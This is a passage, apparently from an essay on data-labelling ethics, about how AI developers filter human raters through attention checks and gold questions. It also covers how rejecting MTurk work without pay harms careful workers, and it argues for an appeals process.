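Coyne calls such a design self-defeating and links it to failing to consider minority preferences when they matter ethically. There is also a risk that a developer presents its raters as the voice of the public while filtering them by how well they agree with its own answers. The developer then keeps control while appearing to share responsibility.

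Coyne doesn't discuss attention checks, but the same distinction applies to them. A rater who didn't read the responses can't extend the designers' judgment or report on a fact, so removing the label is fair if the evidence of inattention is good. It is less clear whether to remove the label of a rater who serves as a representative. Elections count the votes of people who never read a manifesto, and some American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. But a court can dismiss a juror who sleeps through a trial and seat an alternate. A developer could likewise replace an inattentive rater with a new one recruited in the same way. This costs more than reweighting, but it doesn't rely on a group's remaining members to speak for those who were removed.

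### Rejected work

A developer can leave a label out of training and still pay the rater for it. On MTurk, an employer who rejects the work pays nothing and lowers the worker's approval rate, which many employers use to decide who can apply. Saravanos and colleagues required a rate of at least 98%, and a worker with 100 tasks falls below that on the third rejection. If a job allows no mistakes on five gold questions, a careful rater fails 23% of the time, so ten jobs that reject work under this rule could easily produce three rejections.

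The employer saves very little in return. Saravanos and colleagues cite a median wage of $3.01 an hour for American MTurk workers in 2019, which is about 50 cents for a ten-minute job. To save that amount, the employer may cut a careful worker off from much better-paid work.

If a developer refuses payment, the worker should be able to see which item led to the refusal and ask a person to review it. Some people fail instructed items on purpose, and others have a good reason for an unexpected answer to a gold question. Appeals also help the developer find bad checks. If several successful appeals concern the same question, or come mostly from one group, the developer should fix the question and restore the labels it removed.
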